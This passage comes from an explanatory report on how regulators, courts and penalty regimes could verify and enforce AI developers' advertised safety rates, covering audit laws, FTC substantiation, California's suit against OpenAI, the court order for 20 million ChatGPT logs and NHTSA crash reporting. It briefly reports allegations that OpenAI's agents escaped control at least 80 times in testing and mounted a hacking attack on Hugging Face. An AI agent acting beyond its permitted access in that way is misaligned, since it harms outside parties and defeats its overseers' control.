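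Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. If those audits only check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, the developer could pass without anyone counting its unsafe outputs. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. That could help buyers avoid bad auditors, but it wouldn't give auditors access to developers' records.

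California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It creates independent verification organisations, a version of the licensed private verifiers that Scholl criticised. A California State Senate press release says the law sets requirements for the organisations' expertise and methods, but it describes the framework as voluntary. A developer could therefore submit its rate of unsafe outputs for checking, or choose not to submit it if the rate was bad.

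US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. The bill proposes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

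Five days after the bill, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. It therefore gives the government no power to demand documents and sets no penalty for false figures. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety under the accord, an attorney general could still treat the statement as deceptive advertising.

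### Demanding the evidence behind an advertised figure

Since the 1970s, the US Federal Trade Commission has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. A vendor that advertises fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries must therefore have evidence for that rate before the advertisement runs. The FTC can demand the evidence with an order similar to a subpoena, and state attorneys general have similar powers. Texas investigated Pieces under a consumer-protection statute that grants such powers.

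California has a rule that fits advertised rates particularly well. Under section 17508 of its Business and Professions Code, the attorney general and certain other officials can require a company to give them the facts behind an advertising claim made to consumers, if they ask within a year of the claim's last appearance. If the company can't substantiate the claim, the officials can seek to have it withdrawn or changed. They can also tell the public why it is misleading, while taking care to protect legitimate trade secrets. This works much like a confidential inspection, except that the company can't choose the inspector or edit the report. Private plaintiffs can't use this power, and a California appeals court ruled in 2003 that they must prove for themselves that a claim is false.

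The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices lets courts or authorities require a trader to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient. A chatbot developer that keeps its logs secret might therefore be unable to advertise a rate of unsafe outputs based on them.

A developer can avoid these duties, like those in the Pieces settlement, by advertising no rate. Enforcing them too aggressively could lead developers to replace numbers with phrases such as "industry-leading safety".

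### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents.

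The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which relays a report by CyberScoop. The state says OpenAI responded to its subpoena with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested these allegations.

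OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. It pointed to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

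If the state is right about the subpoena, its legal power to demand records did not get them within two months, and a lawsuit may be the only way to have a judge decide which redactions are justified. If OpenAI is right, the state sued a company that was already cooperating. In either case, the figure of 80 is another count given without the total needed to calculate a rate.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

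The best example of a court compelling the kind of records an auditor would need comes from a copyright case. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York, alleging that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often this happens.

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and belonged to people who had no part in it.

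On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs after removing identifying details. She cited the 5 million records in the Concord case as a precedent. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the Concord records were single prompts with their outputs, while its own logs were whole conversations, which reveal much more about a person.

Wang refused on 2 December. She accepted that users' privacy mattered but found that it couldn't prevail when the conversations were clearly relevant and the burden on OpenAI was small. Three safeguards protected users: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI kept, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited who could see it. She also held that conversations without any of the publishers' text could bear on OpenAI's fair-use defence. District Judge Sidney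 Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. He found that she had weighed privacy properly and that the law didn't oblige her to choose the least intrusive option. He distinguished a wiretap case that OpenAI had cited, because ChatGPT's users had given their messages to the company voluntarily.

There is also a statistical argument for producing the full sample because, as in the Concord case, search results alone wouldn't give a rate. With the full sample, the publishers' experts can test their own search methods and know the total number of conversations. If 0.01% of the conversations were relevant, the sample would contain 2,000 relevant ones, enough to estimate that share with a margin of error of about 4% of its value.

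An order like this would easily provide enough conversations for a defect audit. If experts with an accurate grader found no severe defects in 20 million random conversations, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 conversation in 6.7 million contained one. But OpenAI said that the order didn't affect its business and API customers, so a similar sample would leave out most hospitals. The public might also never learn the result, because the lawyers and experts can use the logs only for the case, and the case could settle before anyone presents a rate in court.

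De-identification doesn't fully protect people either. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job in the same conversation can still be identified after their name and email address are removed. An audit of 300,000 responses would expose far fewer people than this order did.

### What carmakers can withhold about crashes

The United States already requires companies to report safety data on vehicle automation and lets them claim confidentiality for some of it. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can mark three parts as confidential business information: the system's version, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed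 for, and the written account of the crash.

Tesla has routinely withheld the written accounts of its crashes. Outsiders can then see that a Tesla crashed in a certain city and how badly people were hurt, but not what the car did. Without the software version, they also can't tell whether an update made crashes more common. In a lawsuit The Washington Post brought to get the data, Tesla has argued that rivals could use the details to judge how well each version performs, which is also why safety researchers want them. Waymo has published accounts of its self-driving cars' crashes, so a company can evidently disclose them and still compete.

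Even the full reports wouldn't give a crash rate, because NHTSA doesn't collect the number of miles driven with each system. The agency warns against using the data to compare companies. Cars that automatically send crash data to their maker also produce more reports than cars whose maker learns of crashes only from complaints, so a manufacturer with good monitoring can look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring. An AI developer that searched hard for defects would have the same problem if regulators only counted its reports.

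NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rule in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing. A drop in reported crashes after the change could therefore reflect the looser rule rather than safer cars.

An AI regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring developers to publish the model version, the number of outputs checked and the number of defects, while keeping the conversations confidential.

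### Penalties compared with the gain from lying

Suppose again that a developer gains $50 million from a false rate. The table shows what it would take for the maximum penalty under each law to match that gain.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it would take to reach $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover of about $1.7 billion |
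| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 50 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 18 violations |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | One violation lasting 200 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 20,000 violations |

At the earlier 5% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $1 billion rather than $50 million. The EU could impose that on a company with a turnover of at least $33 billion, if the company had also given the false rate to the Commission. Reaching $1 billion would take 1,000 violations under SB 53, or a single violation lasting almost 11 years under the Schatz–Warner bill. An annual audit with a 50% chance of catching the lie would reduce the necessary penalty to $100 million, which the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of about $3.3 billion.

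The EU's maximum fine is a weaker deterrent for smaller vendors. A company with turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million, which might not stop it from telling a lie worth $50 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

California's consumer law sets the lowest figure in the table but could produce one of the largest penalties, because a court can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleadingly marketing pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading safety claim,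 the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. If the developer with the false rate had to give up its gain, the penalty needed alongside an annual audit would fall to $50 million, which equals 20,000 violations at $2,500 each.
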